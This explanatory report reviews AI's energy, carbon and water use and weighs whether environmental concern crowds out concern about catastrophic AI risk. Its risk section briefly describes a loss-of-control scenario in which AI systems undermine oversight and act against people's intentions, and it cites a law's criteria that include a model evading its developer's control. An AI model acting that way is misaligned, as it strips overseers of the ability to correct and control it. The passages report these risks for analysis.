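# AI's Energy, Carbon and Water Use in Public Debate, and Its Effect on Concern About Catastrophic Risk

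## What does it mean to treat AI as an environmental issue or as a catastrophic risk?

Artificial intelligence (AI) runs in data centers, large buildings full of computers that use a lot of electricity and, at many sites, evaporate water to keep cool. Many people encounter AI through these buildings, because a developer wants to put one near their town or because they have read that chatbots waste water. Eric Masanet's research review *Estimating data center water use* (2026) reports that about 8,000 English-language news stories mentioned data centers and water use in 2021, and more than 50,000 did in the first half of 2026.

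Some researchers, and now some governments, also fear that advanced AI systems could kill very large numbers of people or permanently escape human control. Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener, two founders of computing, raised early versions of this fear. It and the environmental concern rest on different evidence and call for different remedies, but the same public hears about both. Most research on how the two concerns affect each other comes from the United States in 2025 and 2026, and its findings may not hold in countries with different power grids, different media or less data center construction.

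### Data centers, training and inference

A data center is a building full of computers, called servers, that store data and run software, including AI models. According to *Energy demand from AI*, by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, servers use around 60 percent of a data center's electricity on average. Cooling uses about 7 percent at efficient large sites and over 30 percent at the less efficient ones that ordinary companies run for themselves. Data centers also hold email, bank records and films, and much of their work has nothing to do with AI. But a traditional site uses 10 to 25 megawatts of power, while a large AI site can use more than 100 megawatts, which the IEA equates with the consumption of 100,000 households.

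An AI model is a very large set of numbers, and training is the computation that sets them. Developers feed in billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers whenever the output is wrong. The first phase of training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that governments commissioned after a 2023 summit. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few companies can afford that, so training is concentrated in a small number of very large sites.

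Inference is the computation a trained model performs each time someone uses it. A short written answer takes little electricity. Video, long chains of reasoning and multi-step tasks can take hundreds or thousands of times more, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A figure for "the energy AI uses" may refer to training, inference or both. Someone who gives up chatbots for the sake of the environment reduces inference, but the electricity for training the model has already been used.

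Both kinds of computation turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and the equipment fails if that heat isn't removed. The IEA expects that by 2027 a single advanced rack, the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households. In Masanet's account of cooling, air or liquid passes over the chips, absorbs their heat and transfers it to a second liquid, which a refrigeration machine chills again. A third loop carries the heat outdoors. At many conventional sites, this loop ends in a cooling tower, where warm water sprays down through rising air and some of it evaporates, so operators must keep adding more. A dry cooler instead blows outside air over sealed coils. It needs almost no water after the first filling but has usually used more electricity, so operators have had to choose between saving water and saving power. Newer AI racks may ease this tradeoff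 because some designs can use coolant as warm as 45°C, which outside air can cool without refrigeration in most climates for most of the year.

Water withdrawal and water consumption are often confused. Withdrawal is all the water that a user takes from a source, while consumption is the part that does not return to it, mostly because it evaporates. Withdrawal can be much larger than consumption at the power plants that supply data centers. Masanet gives commonly cited ranges, across types of plant, of zero to more than 200 liters per kilowatt-hour for withdrawal and zero to less than 5 for consumption. A reporter who mistakes one measure for the other can therefore greatly misstate water use.

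Treating AI as an environmental issue means asking how large its footprint is and where it occurs. The footprint is the energy use, carbon emissions and water use that analysts attribute to AI within a stated accounting boundary, which might include only the chips, the whole data center, or the power plants and chip factories as well. Data centers of all kinds used about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity in 2025, but they are clustered, so a load that is a tiny share of the world total can strain a county's grid.

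### Catastrophic risk

Catastrophic risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. One route is misuse, in which a person, group or state uses AI to do something like build a biological weapon or attack infrastructure. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. Another route is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people cannot regain it, or can do so only at extreme cost. Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for this: systems able to undermine oversight, a tendency to use that ability against people's intentions, and a deployment that gives them the opportunity. Experts disagree sharply about this route, with some considering extinction plausible and others expecting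 that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring would catch the danger in time. The third route is concentration of power. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the argument that rulers and firms have always needed other people's labor and consent, and that whoever owns AI able to replace both may escape the checks this need imposed.

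California's SB 53, a 2025 law on large AI developers, sets a low threshold for catastrophic risk. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) requires that a single incident kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded its developer's or user's control. A data center that emptied an aquifer would therefore not qualify, however much damage it caused.

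Saeri and colleagues used a different definition of catastrophe, under which environmental harm qualifies. They asked 272 experts about 24 risks and defined a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses within five years. Assuming that governments and companies took cost-effective precautions, the experts put the chance of an environmental catastrophe from AI at 12 percent, the same figure as for weapons and cyberattacks. This match is less striking than it looks because experts rated only risks within their own expertise, so the two figures may come from different people, and because a $100 billion loss counts the same on the scale as a million deaths. Forecasting tournaments that set the threshold near 800 million deaths produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 percent by 2030.

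Institutions have classified AI's environmental impacts in opposite ways. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) wrote *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* for a German government project on "systemic and existential risks". The International AI Safety Report covered environmental impacts in its 2025 edition but dropped them in 2026 to concentrate on dangers that arise at the frontier of AI's abilities. Asking whether environmental concern displaces concern about catastrophic risk makes sense only if the two are separate, which requires defining catastrophic risk narrowly, as mass death, loss of control or extinction through what AI systems do or what people do with them.

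### Two links between AI and climate change

"AI is a climate problem" can express two unrelated claims. The footprint claim is that AI harms the climate because power plants burn gas and coal to supply data centers, which raises emissions. An inventory of emissions can confirm or refute this claim, and evidence that AI saves more energy elsewhere than it uses could also refute it. Clean electricity would remove most of the problem.

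The climate analogy is the claim that AI is a danger *like* climate change. Both are global, experts have warned of both, and in both cases whoever holds back bears the burden alone. Saeri and colleagues describe how a developer that slows down to invest in safety loses ground to competitors, while the benefit spreads across society. Similarly, a country that cuts its emissions bears the expense itself, while everyone enjoys the cooler planet. The analogy doesn't depend on how much carbon dioxide AI emits, so it would be as good or as bad if every data center ran on solar power. AI's environmental footprint, in turn, doesn't depend on AI becoming more capable than it is today.

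Writers who use the environmental analogy disagree about how far it goes. *Towards Responsible Governing AI Proliferation* (2024) prefers it to the more common comparison with the atomic bomb, arguing that cheap and widely available AI would spread risk through many self-interested decisions rather than one vast state project. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws hope from environmental diplomacy, particularly the Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer, but adds that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) also stresses the difference in speed, saying that a sudden leap to superintelligence would resemble a temperature rise of 100 degrees in a week. It also likens people who deny AI risk to people who deny climate change, but that comparison is weak because it presumes a scientific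 consensus on AI that Bengio and colleagues did not find five years later.

Prominent warnings about extinction from AI have often left out climate change. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) quotes Oliver Dowden, then Britain's deputy prime minister, who told the United Nations in 2023 that this risk belonged alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Confusing these two concerns makes public opinion harder to study. A respondent who agrees that AI is as serious a threat as climate change may be thinking of catastrophe, while one who agrees that AI is bad for the climate is thinking of emissions from power plants. A search of news archives for "AI" and "climate" returns articles about both.

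### Framing, salience and three accounts of how the concerns interact

Framing means presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out, which affects how people judge it. A city that plans to close a street to cars can describe the change as a safer walk to school or as the loss of forty parking spaces, and support for the plan will depend on which description it uses. People can likewise describe a data center as a source of jobs, a drain on the local water supply, or the place where a company trains a dangerous AI system.

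Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how much it weighs in a person's judgment or vote. Someone whose basement flooded last week will think about drains at the next council election, even if the drains were just as bad a year ago. Salience can affect experts too. When Saeri and colleagues let their whole panel choose its top concerns, overreliance on AI ranked eighth of 24, while the specialists who rated its severity had ranked it twentieth. Saeri and colleagues suggest salience as one possible reason for the difference.

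Crowding out occurs when a rise in attention to or concern about one issue reduces attention to or concern about another. This is plausible because public attention, front-page space and legislative time are all limited. The usual worry in this debate is that people who come to see AI as a water and power problem will stop listening to warnings about catastrophe. Some critics make the opposite charge, that talk of extinction distracts from harms already under way.

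On a rival account, the two concerns do not compete. They may be independent, each rising and falling in response to different events. Or they may reinforce each other, because a person who learns to distrust AI companies over water becomes more likely to distrust them over safety.

The coalition account is about action more than belief. People who oppose a data center to protect their wells and people who fear losing control of AI may both support a moratorium, a legal halt (usually temporary) on approving or building data centers. They can do so without adopting each other's reasons.

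| Account | A person's worries | News space | Legislation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | Reading about AI's resource use lowers concern about catastrophe | Catastrophe stories become fewer as data center stories multiply | Legislators who take up data center bills pass fewer AI safety bills |
| Independence | Reading about resource use leaves concern about catastrophe unchanged | Each topic follows its own events, such as a rise in power prices or a new model | Each kind of bill advances or fails for its own reasons |
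| Mutual reinforcement | Reading about resource use raises concern about catastrophe | Coverage of AI grows as a whole, and both topics gain | Data center fights draw legislators to AI, and some go on to write safety bills |
| Coalition | Worries may stay the same, but people back a cause that began with others | Stories show both groups at the same events | Groups campaign jointly, and data center opponents supply votes for safety rules |

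These predictions are hard to test. Some people worry about most things, so finding that the same survey respondents fear both water shortages and extinction is weak evidence that the two fears reinforce each other. Nor does it refute crowding out, since habitual worriers might have feared extinction even more without the news about water. Experiments that randomly assign people to read about one danger avoid this problem, but they mostly measure effects that appear within minutes.

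In news coverage, counts and shares can give different answers about whether environmental stories are displacing stories about catastrophe. Suppose a newspaper runs 20 stories on AI catastrophe and 10 on data centers one year, then 20 and 100 the next. The share about catastrophe falls from two thirds to one sixth, but the number of catastrophe stories stays the same. Only a fall in that number, or a failure to grow when events gave reason to, would suggest displacement. The three columns can also show different results. For example, editors with limited space could cut catastrophe stories while their readers' fears did not change.

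Crowding out is hardest to detect in legislation, because the effect would be bills that were never written. Masanet cites a count of more than 120 local, state and federal policies on data center water use that American officials have introduced since January 2025. California enacted SB 53, an AI safety law, in September of that year. Lawmakers can evidently work on both issues at the same time, but this doesn't show how many safety bills they would have introduced without the debate over water.

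## How much energy, carbon and water does AI use?

Nobody meters AI's electricity use separately, so analysts estimate it in two ways. Some start from the hardware, as the IEA's model does, using the number of servers shipped and the power they draw. Others measure or estimate the electricity used by one task, such as a chatbot's answer, and multiply by the number of tasks. The two methods give very different results. Chatbot answers seem to account for only a few percent of the electricity that AI hardware uses, so people who quote one kind of figure can easily misunderstand people who quote the other.

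### The world total and AI's share

*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (IEA, 2026) estimates that data centers of all kinds used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024 and 485 TWh in 2025. One terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours (kWh), the unit on a household bill. The world used 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. Data centers therefore accounted for about 1.7 percent, slightly above the rounded 1.5 percent that the agency usually gives.

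About a third of that electricity went to AI. Sites built around AI chips used 155 TWh in 2025. Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, estimates that AI uses roughly 0.5 percent of the world's electricity and less than 0.2 percent of the world's total energy. AI's use is hard to separate exactly because ordinary data centers run some AI too. But *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of published energy estimates, cites a figure close to a third from the research company Gartner, which puts AI-optimized servers at 31 percent of data center electricity in 2026.

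The IEA's central projection for data center electricity use in 2030 was 945 TWh in its 2025 report and 950 TWh in April 2026. Its *World Energy Outlook*, published in November 2026, raised the figure to roughly 1,000 TWh in a scenario that follows governments' stated policies, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). In the April projection, AI-focused sites triple their use to about 465 TWh, half the total. The agency's high and low cases are within about 100 TWh of the central one in 2030, because data centers take years to build and developers have to wait for transformers, turbines and grid connections. The cases differ widely after 2030. Gartner expects more than 1,200 TWh in 2030.

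Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, reported that the November outlook projects a 70 percent increase in data centers' carbon dioxide emissions by 2030. In April the IEA projected that these emissions would reach about 350 million tonnes in 2035, double the current level, implying about 175 million tonnes now. If AI-focused sites use the same mix of power plants as other data centers, they account for about 55 million tonnes of the current total.

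Estimates of water use are weaker, partly because many large operators don't disclose it for each site. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) projects that US data centers will withdraw 80 to 150 billion gallons (300 to 570 billion liters) of water in 2030 if they use as much per unit of computing as in 2024. If water efficiency improves rapidly, they could withdraw half as much.

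### What companies disclose about one prompt

Google has published the most detailed company figure. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) reports that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) of electricity. The AI chips used 0.14 Wh of this, the processors and memory around them 0.06 Wh, idle machines held in reserve 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other building overhead 0.02 Wh. Google also reported that the median prompt emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide and consumed 0.26 milliliters of water, about five drops.

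Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 Wh of energy and 0.000085 gallons (0.3 milliliters) of water. He gave no method, but his energy figure is plausible. Bahi found five independent estimates for standard chat services within a factor of 1.8 of one another, all far below a 2023 estimate of 3 Wh.

Both disclosures exclude the electricity used to train the model. Google's figure covers only text prompts, not images or video. It is also a median, so half of all prompts used more, possibly much more. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, notes that prompts range from very short questions to long automated research, and that Google didn't publish the distribution. A small number of heavy requests could therefore use more electricity than all the light ones together. The Decoder, a technology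 news site, objected to Google's comparison of a prompt with nine seconds of television, because the environmental impact comes from billions of prompts a day.

The figures are also about eighteen months old. Google said its energy per prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, so the same short question probably takes less electricity now. But people ask AI systems to do much longer tasks than they did then.

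### How accounting choices change the answer

Google's figure would have been 0.10 Wh instead of 0.24 Wh if the company had counted only its active AI chips, as other studies have. Idle machines belong in the total because a service needs enough machines to meet demand at its busiest hour, which leaves some unused the rest of the day. Bahi found only one estimate that fully counted idle machines, and no per-task estimate that included the energy used to manufacture the hardware.

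Estimating the carbon emissions from electricity use requires deciding which power plants to count. The average method divides a grid's total emissions by its total output, while the marginal method counts only the plants that generate more to meet the extra demand. Suppose a region gets 80 percent of its power from nuclear and wind and the rest from gas plants that emit 0.45 kilograms per kWh. Its average is 0.09 kilograms per kWh, but if the nuclear and wind plants already produce all they can, a new data center's power comes from gas, and its marginal figure is 0.45, five times the average. The average method is suited to estimating someone's share of existing emissions, while the marginal method is better for deciding whether to build.

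Companies can also choose whether to report location-based or market-based carbon emissions. Location-based figures use the emissions of the grid that supplies the site. Market-based figures credit the company for clean electricity it has bought under contract, even if that electricity isn't being generated when the data center is running. Google's figure of 0.03 grams is market-based, according to Brainpool AI's *The energy and greenhouse gas footprint of LLM inference*, a company blog post. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (Vartziotis, Peranidze and colleagues, 2026) gives the US grid average as 0.384 kilograms per kWh. At that rate, Google's 0.24 Wh would produce 0.09 grams, three times the published figure. The choice of method affects figures across the industry, because data center companies hold renewable power contracts equal to almost half of the sector's consumption.

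Water figures vary even more. Masanet applied the design choices from published American studies to one US case and got results that differed about 24-fold. Direct water is what the site uses, mostly for cooling. Indirect water is what power plants use to generate the site's electricity. It can include evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs, but studies often don't state how they treat this evaporation. Embodied water is used to make the equipment.

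The French developer Mistral reported that generating a page of text uses 0.05 liters of water, according to UNU's *A data driven look at AI's growing environmental footprint*. That is almost 200 times Google's figure for a prompt. The gap is poor evidence that Mistral's data centers waste water, because Mistral's number comes from a life-cycle analysis, which includes water used elsewhere in the supply chain, while Google counted only cooling water at its own sites.

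Data centers' share of water use also depends on whether it is measured by withdrawal or consumption. They evaporate about 75 percent of the water they withdraw, while other customers of American public water systems consume about 12 percent on average. Han and colleagues project that, without efficiency gains, data centers would account for 0.6 to 1.1 percent of those systems' withdrawals in 2030 but 4 to 7 percent of their consumption.

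### A year of prompts

Someone who asks a chatbot 20 short questions a day asks 7,300 a year. Bahi's reference value for a short answer is 0.34 Wh, the median of seven estimates. At that rate, a year of questions uses 2.5 kWh of electricity, which causes 0.95 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions at the average carbon intensity of US electricity. Google's and Altman's figures both imply about one liter of water per kWh, or 2.5 liters for the year. Power plants could add up to 12 liters more, at the top of Masanet's range for their water consumption.

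At the IEA's rate of 1,000 households per megawatt, an average household uses 8,760 kWh a year. The year of prompts uses about as much electricity as that household does in two and a half hours, and emits about as much carbon as generating the household's electricity does in that time. The US Environmental Protection Agency usually puts an American family's home water use at about 300 gallons a day, or more than 400,000 liters a year. The chatbot user's 15 liters, which include water used at power plants, equal about 20 minutes of that family's use. If every answer used water at Mistral's rate, the total would be 365 liters, or about eight hours of the family's use.

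### A one-gigawatt site, and what the prompts leave unexplained

A data center that draws one gigawatt all year uses 8.76 TWh, as much as a million households. Real data centers don't run at full power all the time, and at an average of 80 percent this one would use 7 TWh. The largest data center under construction could use as much electricity as 2 million households, according to the IEA. At full load, using electricity with the average US carbon intensity, the one-gigawatt data center would cause 3.4 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions a year. Its cooling could evaporate almost no water if it used dry coolers, or nearly 9 billion liters a year if it used one liter per kWh.

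At 0.34 Wh per prompt, the same electricity would be enough to answer about 70 billion prompts a day. ChatGPT reportedly received 2.5 billion a day in mid-2025, so short questions can't be the reason companies want many such sites.

The IEA did a similar calculation for the whole world, assuming 10 billion queries a day at a generous 1 Wh each, or about 3.65 TWh a year. Ritchie notes that this is roughly 2 percent of what AI-focused sites used in 2025. The other 98 percent must go to training, video, agents, business software, and AI that people use without asking for it, such as search summaries and the systems that select posts and advertisements. Companies don't publish the breakdown. Training even a very large model like Grok 4 reportedly took 0.31 TWh, so a single training run accounts for little of that 98 percent. The IEA judges that inference now uses more energy than training.

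Agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision, use far more electricity than chat. Bahi's reference values are 4.7 Wh for an answer with long reasoning, 124 Wh for a short video and 150 Wh for one task delegated to a coding agent, which is over 400 times the value for a short answer. The reasoning value is uncertain because nine of the ten estimates behind it come from a single modeling study and the range is 1.1 to 34 Wh. Ritchie imagines a heavy user who gives an agent 24 tasks a day at 100 Wh each. That person would use 2.4 kWh a day, about as much as the chatbot user above uses in a year.

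Part of the reason is that at each step of a job, an agent's language model has to take account of everything in the session so far, including instructions, code and earlier results. Servers store a processed copy of this material, which saves most of the work of reprocessing it, but the model still has to read the copy from memory for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes.

Vartziotis and colleagues logged one engineer's use of a coding agent over ten weeks in the summer of 2026. The log covered 752 tasks and nearly a billion tokens, about 95 percent of which were stored text that the model read again. Their own method, which counts the energy used for re-reading, gave about 250 kWh. EcoLogits, an existing estimator that leaves out input text, gave about 10 kWh. Nobody has checked either method against metered electricity for sessions this long, so the true figure could differ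 greatly from both estimates. If the higher estimate is right, the engineer's agent used about 15 percent as much electricity as a household does in ten weeks. Starting each task in a fresh session would have cut the higher estimate by about 60 percent.

The table compares these cases. Carbon is calculated at the US grid average and water at one liter per kWh on site, except for the household, whose water figure is ordinary home use.

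| | Electricity | Carbon dioxide | Water |
|---|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 0.34 Wh | 0.13 g | 0.3 mL |
| 20 short answers a day for a year | 2.5 kWh | 0.95 kg | 2.5 L |
| 24 agent tasks a day for 250 working days | 600 kWh | 230 kg | 600 L |
| One household for a year | 8,760 kWh | 3,400 kg | over 400,000 L |
| A 1 GW site for a year at full load | 8.76 TWh | 3.4 million tonnes | 8.8 billion L |

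By Bahi's rule of thumb, a billion people each using 24 Wh a day draw a constant one gigawatt. A billion people each asking 20 short questions a day would need about 0.3 gigawatts. If they used agents as heavily as in Ritchie's example, they would need 100 gigawatts, or 876 TWh a year, which is more than all the world's data centers used in 2025. Few people use AI that heavily today, and efficiency will improve before a billion do, but estimates based on short questions are still a poor guide to future demand.

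### Is the footprint modest or serious?

People who call the footprint modest mostly compare it with larger totals. AI uses about half a percent of the world's electricity. The IEA expects data centers to account for only about a tenth of the growth in world electricity demand to 2030, with industry, transport and heating among the larger causes. Data centers' emissions would double by 2035 but still be only around 2 percent of the electricity sector's. Energy use per task has also been falling by a factor of at least ten each year.

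Some also argue that AI will save more energy than it uses. This is the weakest part of the case, because the savings depend on companies adopting AI applications, while the power plants that supply data centers are emitting carbon now. The IEA estimates that well-documented applications, such as tuning industrial processes, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 TWh) by 2035, several times what data centers are likely to use in 2030. But it also finds that a lack of digital skills is holding energy companies back.

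The argument for concern is that AI's electricity use is growing quickly. AI-focused data centers used 50 percent more electricity in 2025 than the year before, even though each task was becoming much more efficient. Cheaper computation encourages people to use more of it, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. In the United States, data centers could account for half of all growth in electricity demand over the next five years.

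Carbon emissions depend on the source of the power as well as the amount. Kitson reports that the IEA expects natural gas to supply around 60 percent of American data centers' electricity by 2030, and coal to supply nearly half of the electricity for AI data centers in China. In the European Union, renewables would supply around 70 percent. Worldwide, emissions would grow more slowly than electricity use, so each kWh would produce somewhat less carbon. Total emissions would still rise in a decade when most climate plans require power-sector emissions to fall, and a gas plant that opens in 2028 can run for decades.

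The argument that AI's environmental footprint is modest works well against the claim that someone harms the climate by asking a chatbot questions, but it is a much weaker reason to ignore what utilities build for data centers.

### Why a small share can be a large local burden

Data centers use about 26 percent of Virginia's electricity, 21 percent of Ireland's and 79 percent of Dublin's, according to Carbon Brief's *Five charts that put data centre energy use and emissions into context*. Ritchie compares this concentration to running all the world's kettles or microwaves from a handful of grids. *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides (Kauf, 2026), shows that 19 of the 21 large AI sites under construction in the United States are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

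A grid needs enough power plants and lines to meet demand in its busiest hour. Even proposed projects make planning harder, because planners can't tell which ones will be built. In Texas, large customers waiting for a connection, most of them data centers, had asked for 63 gigawatts in December 2024 and over 230 gigawatts by January 2026, while the state's record peak demand is 85 gigawatts. In Alberta, Canada, requests exceeded the province's peak demand, and the grid operator temporarily limited new connections to 1.2 gigawatts.

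Whether a data center raises its neighbors' electricity prices depends on the local system. A large, steady customer can lower prices by sharing the fixed costs if there is spare capacity. But when supply is tight, its demand can require new plants and lines, and regulators decide how much of that cost other customers pay.

Water use also has peaks that yearly totals hide. Many sites evaporate most of their water during the hottest days, when residents also need the most. Han and colleagues find that a data center's use on its peak day is often six times its daily average, and sometimes more than ten times. A site that withdraws 100 million gallons a year averages 274,000 gallons a day. If its peak is ten times that, the town's pumps, pipes and treatment works must be able to deliver 2.7 million gallons to it in a day.

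Large data centers with evaporative cooling can use more than a million gallons of water on a peak day, and some planned ones may use 8 million. In Newton County, Georgia, a developer asked for 6 million gallons a day, which could have used up the county's spare supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the water authority said. Adding supply is slow and expensive. A project in Indiana to add 25 million gallons a day, partly for a data center, will take about six years and cost more than $1 billion, including its wastewater works.

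Han and colleagues estimate that data centers nationwide could require 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity by 2030. New York City's average supply is about 1,000 million. If the industry cut its water intensity by 10 percent every year, the range would fall to 227 to 604 million. Dry cooling avoids most of this water demand but can increase the load on the grid. At one company's planned Louisiana sites, evaporative cooling reduces electricity demand during the summer peak by 25 to 35 percent compared with dry cooling.

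Grid connections can take five to ten years in many places, so American developers have turned to gas turbines on their own land. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects in the United States. Only about a fifth have begun clearing land or building, and the IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts of on-site gas power worldwide by 2030, mostly in the United States. To stay reliable, a site without a grid connection has to install 30 to 70 percent more generating capacity than it would otherwise need. Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog, so on-site turbines can pollute the air near homes.

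The best-known case is in Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI opened its Colossus data center in 2024. It ran gas turbines there before it had air permits, treating them as exempt temporary equipment. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, which opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. The county health department issued a permit for 15 that July. The site is near Boxtown, a historically Black neighborhood already near heavy industry. Air tests for the city in June 2025 found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but did not measure ozone, the main component of smog.

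## How did AI's resource use become a news story, and how accurate was the reporting?

Most coverage of AI's resource use has relied on a few memorable comparisons, such as five cars, a bottle of water or ten Google searches. Each began as a researcher's estimate or an executive's remark, made with little information from the companies that ran the models. Others then repeated it without its qualifications.

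### Five cars

The first comparison came from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP*, which Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum (2019) of the University of Massachusetts Amherst wrote to show researchers who build language software how much energy their work used. They ran well-known models on graphics cards for up to a day each, recorded the power, and multiplied it by the training times the models' developers had reported. They added 58 percent for cooling and other overhead, the average for data centers at the time, and converted the electricity to carbon dioxide at the average US rate.

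Most of the results were small. Training the larger version of the Transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, emitted an estimated 192 pounds (87 kilograms) of carbon dioxide. Training Google's BERT emitted an estimated 1,438 pounds, somewhat less than one passenger's share of a flight between New York and San Francisco.

Google researchers had found an improved Transformer using neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries thousands of variations on a model's design. Strubell and colleagues calculated that this search would have emitted 626,155 pounds (284 metric tons) of carbon dioxide equivalent. They worked from Google's description and didn't run the search themselves. Their table listed the figure alongside the lifetime emissions of an average car, 126,000 pounds including fuel.

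One of the three posted the table on Twitter, where many people shared it. MIT Technology Review then ran a story by the journalist Karen Hao whose headline equated training "a single AI model" with the lifetime emissions of five cars. The summary in Slashdot's *Training a Single AI Model Can Emit As Much Carbon* gave the 626,000 pounds as the possible emissions from training "several common large AI models". This coverage would have been misleading even if the 284 tons had been right, because the search covered about 15,000 candidate models and Google ran it once. The same researchers estimated that training the large Transformer in the ordinary way emitted less than a three-thousandth as much.

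The 284-ton estimate was also wrong. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) recalculated the figure from Google's records. Nearly all of them worked at Google, and they included the people who had run the search. They found the search had emitted 3.2 tons, so the published estimate was 88 times too high.

Strubell and colleagues' largest error was to assume that Google had tested every candidate model at full size. Google had instead used a smaller model, given it an eighth as much data at each step, and scaled up only the best designs. This error inflated the estimate by a factor of 18.7. They also assumed standard graphics cards, while Google had used its own AI chips, which did the same work with less than a third of the energy, and they assumed average data center overhead of 58 percent, while the Georgia site that ran the search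 had 10 percent. These two errors inflated the estimate by a further factor of about five. The source of the electricity made almost no difference, because Georgia's grid was only slightly dirtier than the national average.

Patterson and colleagues acknowledged that Google's original paper had scattered the necessary details over several sections, and they didn't accuse the Massachusetts team of carelessness. They also argued that the search had been worthwhile, because using the improved design to train one chatbot, Meena, avoided 48.5 tons of emissions, about 15 times what the search had caused.

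Other researchers made the error worse. Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink*, found papers that mistook the emissions from the search for the emissions from training the model it had found. Training that model cost about $40 and emitted 2.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so these papers overstated its emissions by a factor of about 120,000. A widely read article called "The Carbon Impact of Artificial Intelligence" converted the 284 tons into 125 round-trip flights between New York and Beijing, without saying that the figure was for individual passengers, not whole planes.

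Yet five cars is now too low an estimate for the largest models. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) cites company reports that training Google's Gemma models emitted about 1,250 tons and training Meta's Llama 3 family emitted 11,390 tons. By the 2019 table, Meta's total equals the lifetime emissions of about 200 cars. The evidence behind the 2019 headline did not show that training one large model emits as much as several cars, but within a year this was true of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, whose training emitted 552 tons.

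Andy Masley, a blogger and former physics teacher who considers the alarm over data centers mostly unfounded, objects to comparing a model's training emissions with those of cars, however many cars are used. He argues that a car serves one household, while hundreds of millions of people may use a single AI model. Divided among 100 million users, Llama 3's training emissions would be about 114 grams per person.

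### "Stochastic Parrots"

The five-cars figure reached a larger audience through a dispute at Google. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led the company's ethical AI team, and several coauthors submitted a conference paper on the dangers of large language models. Managers objected to the paper, and Gebru said publicly that Google had forced her out. Jeff Dean, the head of Google AI, told staff that she had offered to resign unless the company met certain conditions. He also complained that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient.

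MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) repeated the comparison with five cars. It advised readers to treat such numbers as "minimums", because developers train a model many times before finishing it. This was fair for BERT but backwards for the architecture search, which already consisted of thousands of training runs. In the same month, an AI researcher writing in The Conversation told general readers that, by some estimates, training "an AI model" produced as much carbon as building and driving five cars.

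The conference paper *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), published in March 2021, began its section on environmental costs by contrasting the 5 tons of carbon dioxide an average person causes in a year with the 284 tons attributed to training a model. It wrongly stated that Strubell and colleagues had trained the model, but it mentioned the architecture search, which the headlines had left out. It could not have cited the correction, which came out a month later.

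Dean co-wrote the correction, so readers had reason to suspect that Google was defending itself. But the paper shows its inputs and arithmetic, and Dean and his co-authors thanked Strubell for her suggestions. Strubell also co-wrote *Misinformation by Omission*, which attributes the misuse of her figure to readers who generalized from one unusual case to all AI training. It does not mention that the figure for that case was 88 times too high.

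By Masley's count, *Stochastic Parrots* has more than 13,600 academic citations, the 2019 estimate has 2,730 and the correction has 1,613. Researchers evidently noticed the correction, but few news outlets covered it. The technology news site VentureBeat did, and pointed out that even by Google's figures, training its models had emitted over 200 tons, about as much as 43 cars emit in a year.

### A bottle of water

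Water became part of the debate after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. The following April, *Making AI Less "Thirsty"* (Li, Yang et al., 2023) estimated GPT-3's water use. The estimate combined OpenAI's rough energy figure for the model with published figures on water and power efficiency from Microsoft, whose data centers ran it. At an average American site, an answer of 150 to 300 words used an estimated 16.9 milliliters, so a 500-milliliter bottle covered about 30 answers. The number of answers per bottle varied from about 10 in Washington State to 70 in Ireland, and the paper summarized the range as "roughly 10-50".

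Only 2.2 of the 16.9 milliliters evaporated at the data center. Power plants accounted for the rest, and in some places much of that evaporated from reservoirs behind hydroelectric dams. Those reservoirs would lose the same water if the data center closed. In *I might have found the specific way*, Masley calculates that leaving them out would cut the Washington State figure from 47.5 milliliters per answer to about 5.5.

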